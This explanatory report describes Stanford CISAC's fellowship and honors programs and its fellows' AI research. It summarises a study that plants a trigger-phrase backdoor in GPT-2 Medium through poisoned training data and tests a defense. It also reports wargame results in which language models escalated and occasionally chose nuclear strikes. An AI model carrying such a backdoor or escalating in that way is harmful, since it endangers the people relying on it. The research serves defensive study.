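# Stanford CISAC's fellowships and honors program as training for AI security researchers

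## What CISAC is and how its two programs work

The Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) is a research center at Stanford University and part of the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI). Its researchers study nuclear weapons, terrorism, biosecurity, emerging technologies and other threats to peace. It also trains people, mainly through two programs. Fellows, most of them academics early in their careers, spend about a year at CISAC on a research project. Stanford undergraduates can join an honors program and write a thesis on international security in their final year. Some fellows and students have worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019. Fellows first studied the politics of AI, and in 2023 Max Lamparth started technical research on language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT. Undergraduates have written theses on AI since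 at least 2024.

### From an arms control course to a research center

CISAC grew out of a class. During the Vietnam War, Stanford professors John Lewis, a China scholar, Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist, and John Barton, a lawyer, found that students at the campus teach-ins knew little about war or how governments make security policy. According to CISAC, they began teaching "Arms Control and Disarmament" in 1970, and CISAC faculty still teach a later version every winter, called "International Security in a Changing World." The Ford Foundation paid for a textbook, then for training and research, and later contributed to an endowment. Stanford finished matching that endowment in 1983 and established the Center for International Security and Arms Control. The center took its present name in 1998, by which time its researchers also studied civil wars and peacekeeping.

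The mix of disciplines dates from the original course. At an anniversary event that CISAC (2009) transcribed, Barton recalled that Lewis lectured on deterrence, Panofsky and his fellow physicist Sidney Drell on nuclear weapons, two historians on Europe and NATO, and Joshua Lederberg of the medical school on chemical and biological warfare. Since 1983 the center has had two co-directors from different disciplines, starting with Lewis and Drell. The political scientist James Fearon became social science co-director in September 2026, according to CISAC's *James Fearon to Co-Lead the Center for International Security and Cooperation*, and his current research includes AI and the stability of nuclear deterrence. Mykel Kochenderfer, an aerospace engineer who works on AI safety, joins him as natural science co-director on January 1, 2027. William Perry, a former co-director and US Secretary of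 Defense, told the 2009 audience that he saw this mixture of political and physical science nowhere else, but that he didn't think the center did it well enough.

In 1983 the Carnegie Corporation of New York gave CISAC money to bring in mid-career scientists as fellows. Spangenburg's *How to Study Arms Control* described the program three years in. Drell wanted to "restock the talent pool of scientists" who could criticize or advise on security policy. One fellow, Benoit Morel, was a theorist of elementary particles who gave up a return to physics in Europe, and about half of the science fellows made a similar change of career. They arrived with their technical training complete and learned arms control at Stanford. The fellowship still works in much the same way, so this approach matters for AI.

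### Three meanings of "AI security"

The phrase "AI security" covers three kinds of work, and people at CISAC have a connection to all of them.

AI security can mean making AI systems safe and hard to misuse. Kochenderfer's research is in this area. His earlier work led to ACAS X, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and recommends maneuvers to pilots to avoid collisions. He now applies lessons from aviation safety to AI. In FSI's *Mykel Kochenderfer to Join the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026), he says he worries about "premature reliance on these technologies before they have been adequately validated."

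It can also mean studying how AI affects war and relations between states. In 2026 CISAC advertised a postdoctoral position on AI in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders would order the use of nuclear weapons. Part of the job is to design wargames, exercises in which people play decision-makers in an invented crisis.

The last area is the use of AI for security tasks. Lieutenant Colonel Ray Ragan, an Army reservist at CISAC for 2026–27, has spent the past few years working on applications of AI to business and warfighting, according to CISAC. But his Stanford project is about how AI speeds up the global contest over public narratives, so it belongs with the study of AI's effects on international politics.

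These kinds of work call for different skills. Someone who studies AI and nuclear crises needs political science, a way to gather evidence about how leaders decide, and a fair understanding of what AI systems can do. Someone who tests a language model for dangerous behavior must know how to program, run experiments on the model and interpret the results. A year at CISAC could prepare someone well for one of these jobs but hardly at all for the other.

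### Who the fellows are

Predoctoral fellows come to CISAC while they finish a PhD, and postdoctoral fellows come after it. According to CISAC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the center rarely takes predoctoral fellows who are not in the last year of their degree, because predoctoral and postdoctoral applicants compete in the same pool. Junior faculty can apply too. For 2026–27 CISAC also invited mid-career professionals from law, the military, government, science, policy and international organizations, although an older version of the FAQ describes places for mid- to late-career applicants as occasional. Military officers come as visiting scholars, and those in the 2025–26 class held fellowships from the Army War College or the Air Force.

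Cooper (2025), in *The Center for International Security and Cooperation at Stanford Seeking Applicants*, put the number of places at about eight to ten a year for predoctoral, postdoctoral and junior faculty fellows. The exact number depends on funding and on who applies. Recent classes fit that figure if officers are excluded. CISAC named thirteen people for each of 2025–26 and 2026–27, of whom nine were civilians and four were officers. The civilians in the 2026–27 class are five postdoctoral and four predoctoral fellows.

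Fellowships last nine to twelve months, and CISAC sometimes renews them. Fellows receive a stipend and access to health insurance but have to find their own housing. They do not have to be US citizens. Outside funding gives applicants no advantage, because CISAC judges funded and unfunded candidates together.

An application consists of:

- a form and a CV
- a graduate transcript (optional for junior faculty and professionals)
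- a research prospectus or dissertation description of up to 1,500 words, with a 200-word abstract
- a writing sample of up to 50 pages
- three confidential letters of recommendation

Candidates submit one application, and the selection committee considers them for every fellowship they are eligible for. For 2027–28, CISAC listed eight fellowships, three of them on AI, and closed applications on December 2, 2026. Most fellows pursue their own projects, but for a few fellowships, including two of those on AI, CISAC chooses the project and supervisors in advance.

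### A fellow's year

In the first month, a fellow writes an Individual Development Plan and goes over it with a faculty mentor. CISAC assigns a Stanford mentor even if the fellow already has a mentor at another university. The two meet at least once a month to refine the topic, review progress and talk about the fellow's career. Fellows attend a weekly research seminar. Each fellow also coordinates one panel and hosts a dinner with the panelists, which CISAC pays for. CISAC expects each fellow to finish the year with several chapters of a dissertation or book, at least one article for a peer-reviewed journal, or both.

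All of this teaches research, and most of it would be familiar to a young scholar in any good department. The seminar's audience is less typical, since the 2026–27 class includes a nuclear engineer and an epidemic modeler, and a political scientist may have to explain a research design to either of them.

The training in policy work is more distinctive. A Fellows' Policy Workshop meets two or three times in a typical month. For it, each fellow writes at least one policy document, either for a mock congressional testimony or for a simulation of the National Security Council, where a US president's senior advisers discuss foreign and military policy. Fellows must also turn their research into an op-ed or another short media piece, but not a blog post. Some fellows play heads of state in the winter simulation for "International Security in a Changing World." These exercises give fellows practice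 in writing briefly for officials and the public, and in arguing from a decision-maker's position.

A fellow's remaining duty is to submit a short report each quarter on research, writing and presentations. The report is mostly administrative, but it sets four fixed dates a year by which the fellow should have work to show.

### The honors program

CISAC added the Interschool Honors Program in International Security Studies in 2000. It is open to Stanford students of any major or citizenship, and they receive the honors in addition to their ordinary degree. Students apply in the winter of their third (junior) year. For the 2027–28 group, CISAC takes applications from December 7, 2026 to February 15, 2027.

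Applicants need a grade point average of at least 3.3, which they must maintain throughout the program, and a letter from a faculty member or teaching assistant who knows their work. They also need an adviser before they apply. At least one adviser must be a member of Stanford's Academic Council, which in practice means a professor of any rank, a senior fellow or a center fellow. A student who wants to work with anyone else, such as a postdoctoral researcher, must add a co-adviser from the Council.

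The program itself has five parts, which the Stanford Bulletin's *International Security Studies (IHN)* sets out along with a minimum of 12 course units:

- **Courses.** Students take two of three: "International Security in a Changing World," "Spies, Lies, and Algorithms," and a course on technology, security and sustainability.
- **Internship.** Before senior year they complete a policy-relevant internship or similar experience.
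- **Honors college.** For two weeks in September, in Washington and at Stanford, they discuss their thesis ideas with officials, legislators, journalists and think tank scholars.
- **Seminars.** A one-unit course in the spring of junior year introduces thesis research. A weekly seminar then runs through all of senior year, with instruction in research methods and discussion of draft chapters.
- **Thesis.** Each student writes an original thesis and deposits it in Stanford's electronic repository. Without the deposit there are no honors.

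Students have to be on campus for all three quarters of senior year, which rules out study abroad.

Much of the honors program dates from 2008–09 or earlier. The Stanford Bulletin for that year listed an internship, a September honors college in Washington, a year-long seminar and a thesis with policy implications, and "International Security in a Changing World" was one of the recommended courses. The rest of the coursework has since become lighter. Ideally, applicants in 2008–09 would have taken "International Security", "Technology and National Security" and at least one related class from a list that ranged from economic policy to the sociology of organizations. CISAC kept the same pattern of two named courses and a third for 2016–17.

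CISAC has also broadened the internship over the same period. It once had to be with a security-related organization, but CISAC now also accepts work at technology companies if it has significant policy implications, and substantial research assistance to a Stanford scholar on a security or policy project. This helps students who come to AI from the technical side only up to a point, because CISAC still excludes independent research with a faculty member, according to its answers to applicants' questions. Anyone counting on laboratory time would do well to ask CISAC first.

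The program is small, with eleven students in 2024–25, eight in 2025–26 and twelve in 2026–27. In 2016 CISAC counted more than 150 alumni from over 21 departments and programs, and it now reports over 200 alumni and 28 departments. The newer alumni figure is probably a minimum, since CISAC has used the same one in three successive annual announcements.

### Where technical skill comes from

Neither program's general requirements include training in machine learning, the methods engineers use to build systems such as language models. A fellow can fulfill all of CISAC's listed duties without writing code. The honors courses cover security policy, and the seminar teaches students to research and write a thesis in that field. Participants have to gain technical skills from earlier study or from an adviser elsewhere at Stanford.

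CISAC assumes this in its fellowship for natural scientists and engineers. It says the fellows bring technical expertise from industry, the national laboratories or the military, apply it to policy questions and become better at explaining science. Even for the post on AI and nuclear command, the center looks for experience with experiments or behavioral data and an "intuition for what AI can and can't do," which is much less than the ability to build or test a model.

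Jessica McLaughlin, a 2005 honors graduate who majored in management science and engineering, is an example of how the arrangement can work for undergraduates. She recalled at CISAC's anniversary that Scott Sagan, a political scientist and Fearon's predecessor as co-director, urged all the honors students to use the skills of their own majors. Her adviser Michael May, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, pressed her to draw on her engineering training. She wrote her thesis on Bayesian updating, a mathematical rule for revising a probability as evidence arrives, and applied it to intelligence analysis with the Iraq war as her case. She used mathematics from her degree on a problem supplied by CISAC, with an adviser who knew both engineering and security.

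A student with a computer science degree could do the same with AI, given the right adviser. Kochenderfer's appointment should make such an adviser easier to find. He directs Stanford's Intelligent Systems Laboratory and, as an associate professor, has the rank that CISAC asks of an honors adviser. As a Stanford undergraduate, he took "International Security in a Changing World" with Sagan.

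## Fellows who study the politics of AI, 2019 to 2026

CISAC hosted cybersecurity researchers before it had an AI fellowship, and it still treats the two subjects as related. Its list of suggested topics groups cyber, AI and autonomous systems under "digital security," and for 2023–24 it offered one fellowship in cybersecurity and another in AI policy.

CISAC's first fellowships for AI came through the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which launched in March 2019 and began sharing fellows with other parts of the university. An early HAI report lists two fellows shared with CISAC for 2019–20. It also shows that the institute spent about $943,000, a tenth of its expenditure, on postdocs and fellows of all kinds.

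### The joint fellowships with HAI

Shazeeda Ahmed, the predoctoral fellow in that first pair, was a Berkeley doctoral student who studied China's social credit system, a patchwork of government blacklists and company scoring schemes meant to reward or punish behavior. She and Vidushi Marda wrote *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a report on the Chinese market for software sold as able to read emotions from faces. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), which she wrote with colleagues, describes how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions hold the AI safety community together and shape what it counts as knowledge.

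Shunryu Colin Garvey, the postdoctoral fellow, came from science and technology studies, which studies how research and society affect each other. In a 2018 conference paper, *AI Risk Mitigation Through Democratic Governance*, written before he came to CISAC, he proposed democratic control as a way to reduce the dangers of AI.

Two more predoctoral fellows arrived in 2022. According to Stanford HAI (2022), Julie George of Cornell was studying when technologies with both civilian and military uses spread from one state to others. Her dissertation compared AI, robotics and cyber technology, and traced where governments and private companies took similar or different paths. She chose these three technologies because they all date from the 1940s and 1950s. Ian Reynolds of American University was writing a history of AI in US military command and control, with attention to the cultural ideas behind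 it.

Reynolds later moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, where his work is much closer to testing AI systems. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 400 expert-written scenarios, on subjects such as military escalation and alliances. Some models recommended escalation significantly more often than others. The models also tended to suggest milder actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Reynolds did this work with a team after leaving Stanford, so it is weak evidence of what CISAC taught him, but it shows that a historian of military AI can go on to evaluate models.

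### Jeffrey Ding on how technology makes states powerful

Jeffrey Ding held a predoctoral HAI-CISAC fellowship in 2020–21 and stayed on as a postdoctoral fellow. In 2022 he became an assistant professor at George Washington University. He studies why technological revolutions make some states more powerful than others, and he gives his fullest answer in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

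In the older view, power goes to the state that leads in inventing new industries. Political scientists such as Robert Gilpin, George Modelski and William Thompson developed versions of this "leading sector" theory. A country's firms create a fast-growing industry, as British firms did with cotton textiles. For a while they have the market largely to themselves, and their monopoly profits feed the country's growth. Rivals eventually copy the technology and the lead shrinks. If this is right, a government should care most about being first, because the monopoly profits don't last long.

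Ding thinks the theory focuses on the wrong technologies and the wrong stage of their development. He concentrates on what economists call general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, are used across many industries and prompt further inventions there. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples.

These technologies raise productivity slowly. The economic historian Paul David gave the classic account in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Many factories at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The bigger savings came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. This redesign required engineers who understood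 both electricity and the particular factory.

In Ding's account, the advantage goes to the state that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. Inventions cross borders fairly easily among advanced economies, so a country can gain a great deal from a technology it did not invent. But it cannot as easily import large numbers of people who can adapt the technology to thousands of ordinary businesses. Ding calls the institutions that produce such people "skill infrastructure." They include engineering schools below the elite level and professional bodies that set common standards.

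His case study of the Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, tests the two theories against each other. The United States pulled ahead economically, although Germany was a strong candidate to become the foremost economy under the leading sector theory. Germany led innovation in chemicals and made nearly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes just before the First World War. By Angus Maddison's estimates, American output per person had passed Britain's by 1913, while Germany's was still about a quarter below Britain's.

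Ding attributes much of the American rise to machine tools and the manufacture of interchangeable parts. The methods spread from firearms to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American universities still trailed Germany's in scientific research, but the land-grant colleges, which Congress supported from 1862, trained many mechanical engineers. Engineers' associations also standardized parts such as screws, so a technique developed in one industry was easier to use in others.

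For AI, this suggests counting breakthroughs is a poor way to judge the competition between the United States and China. Ding argues China has a "diffusion deficit." In the international innovation rankings he used, from around 2020, China placed much higher on measures of invention than on measures of how widely its businesses adopt technology. Based on the history, he advises the United States to train many more people who can apply AI, including at less famous universities and community colleges, and to worry somewhat less about guarding each new discovery.

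Ding argues that some of China's successes make it look better at adopting technology than it is. Its consumers took up mobile payments faster than Americans did, and its high-speed rail network is the largest in the world. But a country can excel at a consumer service like paying by phone while its companies are slow to adopt cloud computing or industrial software, which do more for productivity across the economy. This is a good argument, but it depends on data from before ChatGPT, and Chinese firms' use of AI could have changed a lot since then.

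A harder problem for the theory is that AI may not behave like electricity. If AI systems can do much of the work of adapting themselves to a business, the shortage of engineers matters less and the delay gets shorter. If they can also speed up AI research, an early lead could grow instead of fading, and the leading sector view would fit AI better than it fits Ding's historical cases. Ding expects a long delay mainly because earlier general-purpose technologies had one. That is evidence, but it comes from a handful of technologies, and none of them could do research.

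CISAC can take only part of the credit for this work. Ding was already an AI researcher when he came from Oxford, where he was a doctoral student and led research on China at the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2018 he had published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report on Chinese AI strategy, and started *ChinAI*, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. The book also grew out of his Oxford dissertation. The fellowship was still a substantial help to a young academic. It supported him while he finished the dissertation and began turning it into a book, among scholars who study the rise and fall of states.

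### Later fellows and visiting officers

Johanna Rodehau-Noack, a postdoctoral fellow from 2023 to 2025, studied the hope that science can prevent war. Her subject in 2023–24 was emerging technology in general. By the next year, CISAC described it as AI and machine learning in conflict prevention, with the promise of preventing wars "better, faster, and at a cheaper price point." She asks how such tools change what officials recognize as a conflict. For example, if a forecasting system learns from records of past violence, its users may overlook kinds of conflict that those records leave out.

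Lindsay Rand, a fellow in the same two years, did related work but falls outside this group. She has a background in physics and wrote her dissertation on what quantum sensing, a form of extremely precise measurement, could mean for nuclear deterrence. CISAC described her method as combining technical analysis with historical cases of earlier technologies. That method could be applied to AI, but her fellowship projects were about quantum technology and changing ideas of "vulnerability" in nuclear strategy.

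Anna-Katharina Ferl was a fellow in 2024–25 and 2025–26. She came from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt and studies military uses of AI and autonomy. She focuses on how these systems change what people think humans should do in war, and how that affects the rules governments might agree on. A treaty that requires "human control" of weapons, for example, depends on what its signatories think a human operator contributes.

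The military officers tend to approach AI through ethics. Lieutenant Colonel Mike Cooke, an infantryman and China specialist who visited in 2025–26, studied the ethics of AI and automated systems in combat. Lieutenant Colonel Deborah Gaddis, an Air Force tanker pilot at CISAC for 2026–27, is studying a similar question and how to integrate automated systems into the military. She has a certificate in ethics and emerging military technology from the Naval War College and has written about what AI-based predictive policing implies for the Defense Department. Ray Ragan uses network theory, the study of how connections among people or things produce larger patterns, in his project on public narratives. He also holds patents in applied AI, according to CISAC.

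Cooke and Gaddis had both served for many years before they came to Stanford, and a year there is a short part of their careers. Its value for AI security depends mostly on how they use it afterward. An officer who has spent months studying the ethics of automated weapons may later help decide how a unit uses them, which few academic fellows will do.

### How many fellows name AI

CISAC's annual announcements give a rough measure of how common this work is. The count below includes only people whose profiles list AI or machine learning as a research subject, and leaves out those whose profiles mention only "emerging technology."

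| Class | People profiled | Name AI as a research subject | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 9 | 1 | Lamparth |
| 2024–25 | 13 | 3 | Ferl, Lamparth, Rodehau-Noack |
| 2025–26 | 13 | 2 | Cooke, Ferl |
| 2026–27 | 13 | 2 | Gaddis, Ragan |

That makes eight of 48 places, held by six people. Max Lamparth is the only one of the six whose fellowship project was technical research on AI models. Counting Major Peter Lind, a fighter pilot with a doctorate in international relations, would raise the figure for 2025–26 to three. CISAC says he is interested in AI but that his research is about force projection and international law.

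The profiles are short and omit some expertise. Elsa Kania, a postdoctoral fellow for 2026–27, wrote *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a well-known report on the Chinese military's plans for AI, yet her CISAC profile mentions only "emerging technological developments." The totals are therefore probably a little low, but they show no sign of steady growth. In 2026–27, both people whose profiles mention AI are officers.

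### Outside money for work on AI risk

CISAC has also received grants for AI work separate from the HAI posts. In September 2020, according to its website, the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) gave the center a $67,000 planning grant to explore possible projects on "AI accident risk in the context of technology competition." The concern is that companies or states in a race may use AI systems before testing them properly.

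The foundation also gave CSIS a $118,307 planning grant in the same month for the same purpose, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Strategic and International Studies*.

The planning grant led to a larger one in July 2021, when, according to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy gave CISAC $365,361 to study hypothetical scenarios about AI and strategic stability. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear powers have little reason to strike first, even in a crisis. The subject had moved from accidents in general toward nuclear risk, where CISAC has its deepest expertise. The grant pages list no publications, so it is hard to say what the two grants, roughly $432,000 in total, produced or whether any of the money went to fellows.

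### Three fellowships with set projects

CISAC has not offered dedicated AI fellowships every year. Its call for 2023–24 included the fellowship on human-centered AI policy, but its calls for 2025–26 and, at first, for 2026–27 included none. In the spring of 2026, CISAC reopened applications for 2026–27 to fill two new postdoctoral posts on AI, with a deadline of June 8. It added a third post for 2027–28. Each post lasts one year and is tied to a set project.

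The fellowship on strategic stability and military competition concerns AI in nuclear forces. Colin Kahl, the director of FSI, supervises it with Rose Gottemoeller, Herbert Lin and Jacquelyn Schneider. The project has several connected parts:

- The team builds a dataset of the functions AI performs in nuclear command and control and in other parts of nuclear forces. The fellow may search budget documents for this.
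- The dataset supplies realistic conditions for nuclear wargames.
- AI experts and nuclear experts give their opinions on when AI might strengthen or weaken deterrence.
- Those opinions shape a series of tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a crisis, and then further wargames.

Basing the games on a dataset should keep the scenarios realistic. The dataset is likely to be the weak point, because governments keep much about their nuclear systems secret, and public budgets will reveal more about the United States than about Russia or China.

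Kahl and Andrew Grotto supervise the fellowship on the geopolitics of AI. Its starting point is competition with China over the "AI stack," the layers of technology from chips and data centers up to models and applications. The United States and its allies want to reach foreign markets quickly, but powerful systems bring new risks. CISAC's example is loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. The fellow looks for policies that allow both speed and safety, and studies how middle powers and emerging economies adopt AI.

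Ding's work bears directly on this project. CISAC writes in its description that "first-mover advantages make speed a strategic imperative." This is close to the leading sector view, which Ding spent his fellowship arguing against. If he is right that the largest gains come late and from broad use, a government loses less than it fears by taking a few more months to test a system. It would be useful for a fellow in this post to examine the claim about first-mover advantages before designing policies around it.

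The newest fellowship supports research on whether humans or machines are more likely to obey the laws of armed conflict. The law professor Tom Dannenbaum, Scott Sagan and Schneider supervise it. AI systems don't get tired or want revenge as people do, but they lack compassion and may handle uncertainty badly. The research also covers whether the choice of AI model matters more than the situation, and whether combining people with AI improves compliance or makes people careless because they leave the thinking to the machine.

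For this work, the fellow may write legal scenarios, run surveys and wargames with people, and run the same kinds of exercises with language models. Comparing the results is difficult because a volunteer answering a survey in a quiet room isn't exhausted or grieving for a friend, so the survey could make humans look more law-abiding than they are in combat. Wargames that feel real to participants may reduce this problem but can't remove it. Of the three posts, this one calls for the most direct work with AI systems. CISAC wants someone familiar with writing prompts for AI agents and analyzing the large amounts of data they produce. The fellow doesn't have to build or retrain a model, and a lawyer could qualify.

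It is unclear whether anyone has held either of the first two posts. CISAC's announcement of the 2026–27 class names no holder, although it lists three of the five postdoctoral fellows without a named fellowship. CISAC advertised both posts again for 2027–28, which would make sense whether they were vacant or held by fellows partway through one-year terms.

The set projects change what a fellow is likely to learn. Under the older arrangement, which CISAC still offers, fellows such as Ding and Ferl spent the year on questions they chose themselves. This arrangement suits scholars who already know the field. A set project gives the fellow less freedom but more instruction in a particular method, because the supervisors run the research and need the fellow's help. Someone trained in political science or law could leave with practical experience of wargames, experiments and, in the newest post,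 language models.

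## Max Lamparth's research on language models, 2023 to 2025

Max Lamparth trained as a physicist. He told the Hoover Institution, a public policy center at Stanford, that he used machine learning during his PhD to get results from data and improve experiments, and that he switched to language models in early 2022. By the time he joined CISAC in 2023, he had co-written a paper on how attackers can corrupt these models.

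An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model by slipping bad examples into the text it learns from. The model then works normally until its input contains a secret trigger. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) retrained GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model, on text in which 3 percent of the samples paired a three-word trigger phrase with abusive language. To locate the backdoor, they also built tiny models and replaced the output of one component at a time with its average. The backdoor depended on layers called MLPs, which process each word's representation separately. They then froze a single MLP in GPT-2 Medium so that the retraining couldn't change it. The average probability of a toxic reply to the trigger fell from 0.29 to between 0.12 and 0.14, with no loss in the model's general command of language. This is a useful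 partial defense, but GPT-2 was already old in 2023, and Lamparth and Reuel did not show that the method works on larger models or subtler backdoors.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group of faculty and students working on dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI, supported the early part of this work through a summer fellowship. The fellowship connected Lamparth to Stanford before his postdoctoral post began.

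### A post shared by three centers

Lamparth held the post jointly at CISAC, SERI and the Stanford Center for AI Safety. His advisers were Clark Barrett, a computer scientist; Steve Luby, who works on global health; and Paul Edwards, who works on science, technology and society. Luby and Edwards direct SERI and belong to CISAC.

Lamparth's terms were probably those in the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Postdoctoral Fellowships in Existential Risk*, a call for fellows to start in September 2023. It offered a two-year post, half research and half teaching, with three courses in total. Lamparth taught three courses between 2023 and 2025. CISAC lists no such teaching duty for its ordinary fellows. SERI changed the balance to 70 percent research and 30 percent teaching for the next group, according to 4S's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Postdoc Opportunities* (2023).

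The three centers appear to have shared the cost. Lamparth credits each of them with partial support in his papers but gives no breakdown. SERI also had outside funding. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.5 million over two years for its work on student education, and later a further $630,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative General Support*. Neither grant page mentions Lamparth's post, so it is only possible that this money helped pay his salary.

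### Experts and language models in the same wargame

Lamparth's best-known project at CISAC tests whether language models behave like human experts in a military crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game played by 48 teams, made up of 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia. The language models played the same game separately.

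The game takes place near Taiwan in 2026. Chinese militia boats are crowding a US aircraft carrier group and have fired light weapons at a helicopter. The players act as senior officials advising the president, who gives them three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. The carrier group has a new AI-enabled defense system that can choose targets and fire by itself.

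In the first move, each team recommends rules for using force, choosing from seven options that range from firing at nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire at all costs. By the second move, the president has turned on the AI system regardless of what the team recommended, and the system has killed Chinese fishermen. The team then chooses from 14 responses, including diplomacy, cyber operations, a military draft and an attack.

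The researchers varied three features of the game. The AI system identified threats correctly either 70–85 percent or 95–99 percent of the time, its crew had either basic or extensive training, and in the second move China either tried to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan or called for calm. For each of the eight combinations, a model simulated ten teams of six players, making 80 games for each version of the experiment. A single model wrote each team's entire discussion, about 1,050 words per move, and then stated the team's choices.

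The models broadly resembled the experts. China's behavior affected the choices of the humans and all three models, and the weapon's accuracy affected none of them. Crew training affected only GPT-3.5's choices. Lamparth and colleagues also compared how often humans and models chose each action, and counted a match when they found no statistically significant difference. The last two columns of the table give the probability that a team acted aggressively in the second move, depending on what it did in the first.

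| Players | Actions matching humans, of 21 | Aggressive after an aggressive first move | Aggressive after a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, matches the human experts on the most actions, but counting matches gives every action the same weight. A team that differs from the experts only in whether it gathers foreign intelligence scores 20 out of 21, and so does a team that differs only in opening fire on Chinese ships, which could start a war. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese ships in about 23 more games per hundred than either newer model, and it was also much more likely to call up a draft. With only 48 human teams, a match may just mean that the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

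GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels in about 17 more games per hundred when the researchers included the president's priorities in the briefing than when they left them out, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. The model may have given more weight to protecting American lives.

The simulated discussions were also unlike real ones. Each player usually spoke once, stated a preference and agreed with the others. Instructions to disagree more did not help, and Lamparth and colleagues called the result "farcical harmony." The models failed to play different kinds of people. Their choices did not change significantly when the researchers described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath. This is a serious problem for replacing human players, because wargames are partly a way to learn how different people handle the same crisis.

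The researchers classed 12 of the 14 responses in the second move as aggressive, including deterrence and gathering intelligence. Because almost any active response counts as aggression, the comparison between humans and models is more informative than the aggression percentages.

### Escalation and changing advice

Lamparth also worked on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), a study in which models dealt only with each other. Eight copies of one model each controlled an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The team tested five models in three scenarios: one with no initial conflict, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times.

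The researchers scored each action's severity with the formula 2ˣ − 4, where x is a level from 1 to 6. De-escalation scores −2, ordinary diplomacy 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear use 60. In the scenario without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. All the models built up their militaries in all three scenarios, even though they could have disarmed. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual safety training, used them in about 7 percent.

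As Rivera and colleagues acknowledged, the results for GPT-4-Base are weak evidence about the products people use. The calm scenario was also not entirely calm, since some countries had instructions to change the world order. Still, models with safety training occasionally chose nuclear war in the study, and jumps in escalation were hard to predict.

Both earlier experiments had the models choose from a fixed list of options. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth instead asked five models to advise the president in their own words during a similar Taiwan crisis. They collected 20 answers in each simulation and used a program called BERTScore to compare the meaning of every pair. The inconsistency score was one minus the average similarity. Replacing words with synonyms gives a score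 of about 0.08, while changing a text's meaning gives about 0.37. The researchers took 0.25 as the point at which two answers differ in substance.

Each of the five models gave substantially different answers to the same prompt. One GPT-4 answer recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. Another recommended spending $200 million to speed up automated defenses for the fleet. That pair scored 0.73. The differences shrank but did not disappear when Shrivastava and colleagues turned down the setting that controls randomness. Even with randomness off, the OpenAI models changed their advice when the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning.

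An officer who gets a different plan after rephrasing a question has little reason to trust either plan, even though human advisers might also disagree in such a crisis. The study did not measure how much human advisers would disagree.

### Tests in mental health care

Lamparth saw mental health care as a similar problem, because a single bad answer can do great harm. He worked on it with psychiatrists. The Carnegie Council's *Max Lamparth* lists the Brainstorm Lab in Stanford's psychiatry department as a fourth host.

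For *Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare* (2024), Grabb, Lamparth and Vasan wrote 16 short scripts of messages from people in crisis, with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. They ran each script five times on ten general chatbots, and later on four models adapted for health care. At least two psychiatrists rated each conversation as safe, borderline or unsafe. Claude 3 Opus did best, with 12 safe, four borderline and no unsafe results. Mistral's 7B model had 12 unsafe results. Most models had trouble recognizing mania.

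Grabb and colleagues then tried two fixes. Telling Meta's Llama-2 models to watch for emergencies made their replies safer on average in cases of psychosis, but not mania. Asking models to check replies for safety worked poorly, and the largest Llama-2 model identified only 18 percent of its own unsafe replies. The psychiatrists thought many of the "safe" replies were too guarded, so making a chatbot more cautious would not have been enough.

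*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, tested language models on the daily work of psychiatrists. Clinicians wrote the 203 questions in its dataset, MENTAT, which cover diagnosis, treatment, monitoring, triage (deciding how urgent a case is) and documentation. Every question has five possible answers, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Triage and documentation questions often have more than one reasonable answer, so eight experts rated each of their options from 0 to 100. A statistical model then converted the ratings into the probability that experts would prefer each answer.

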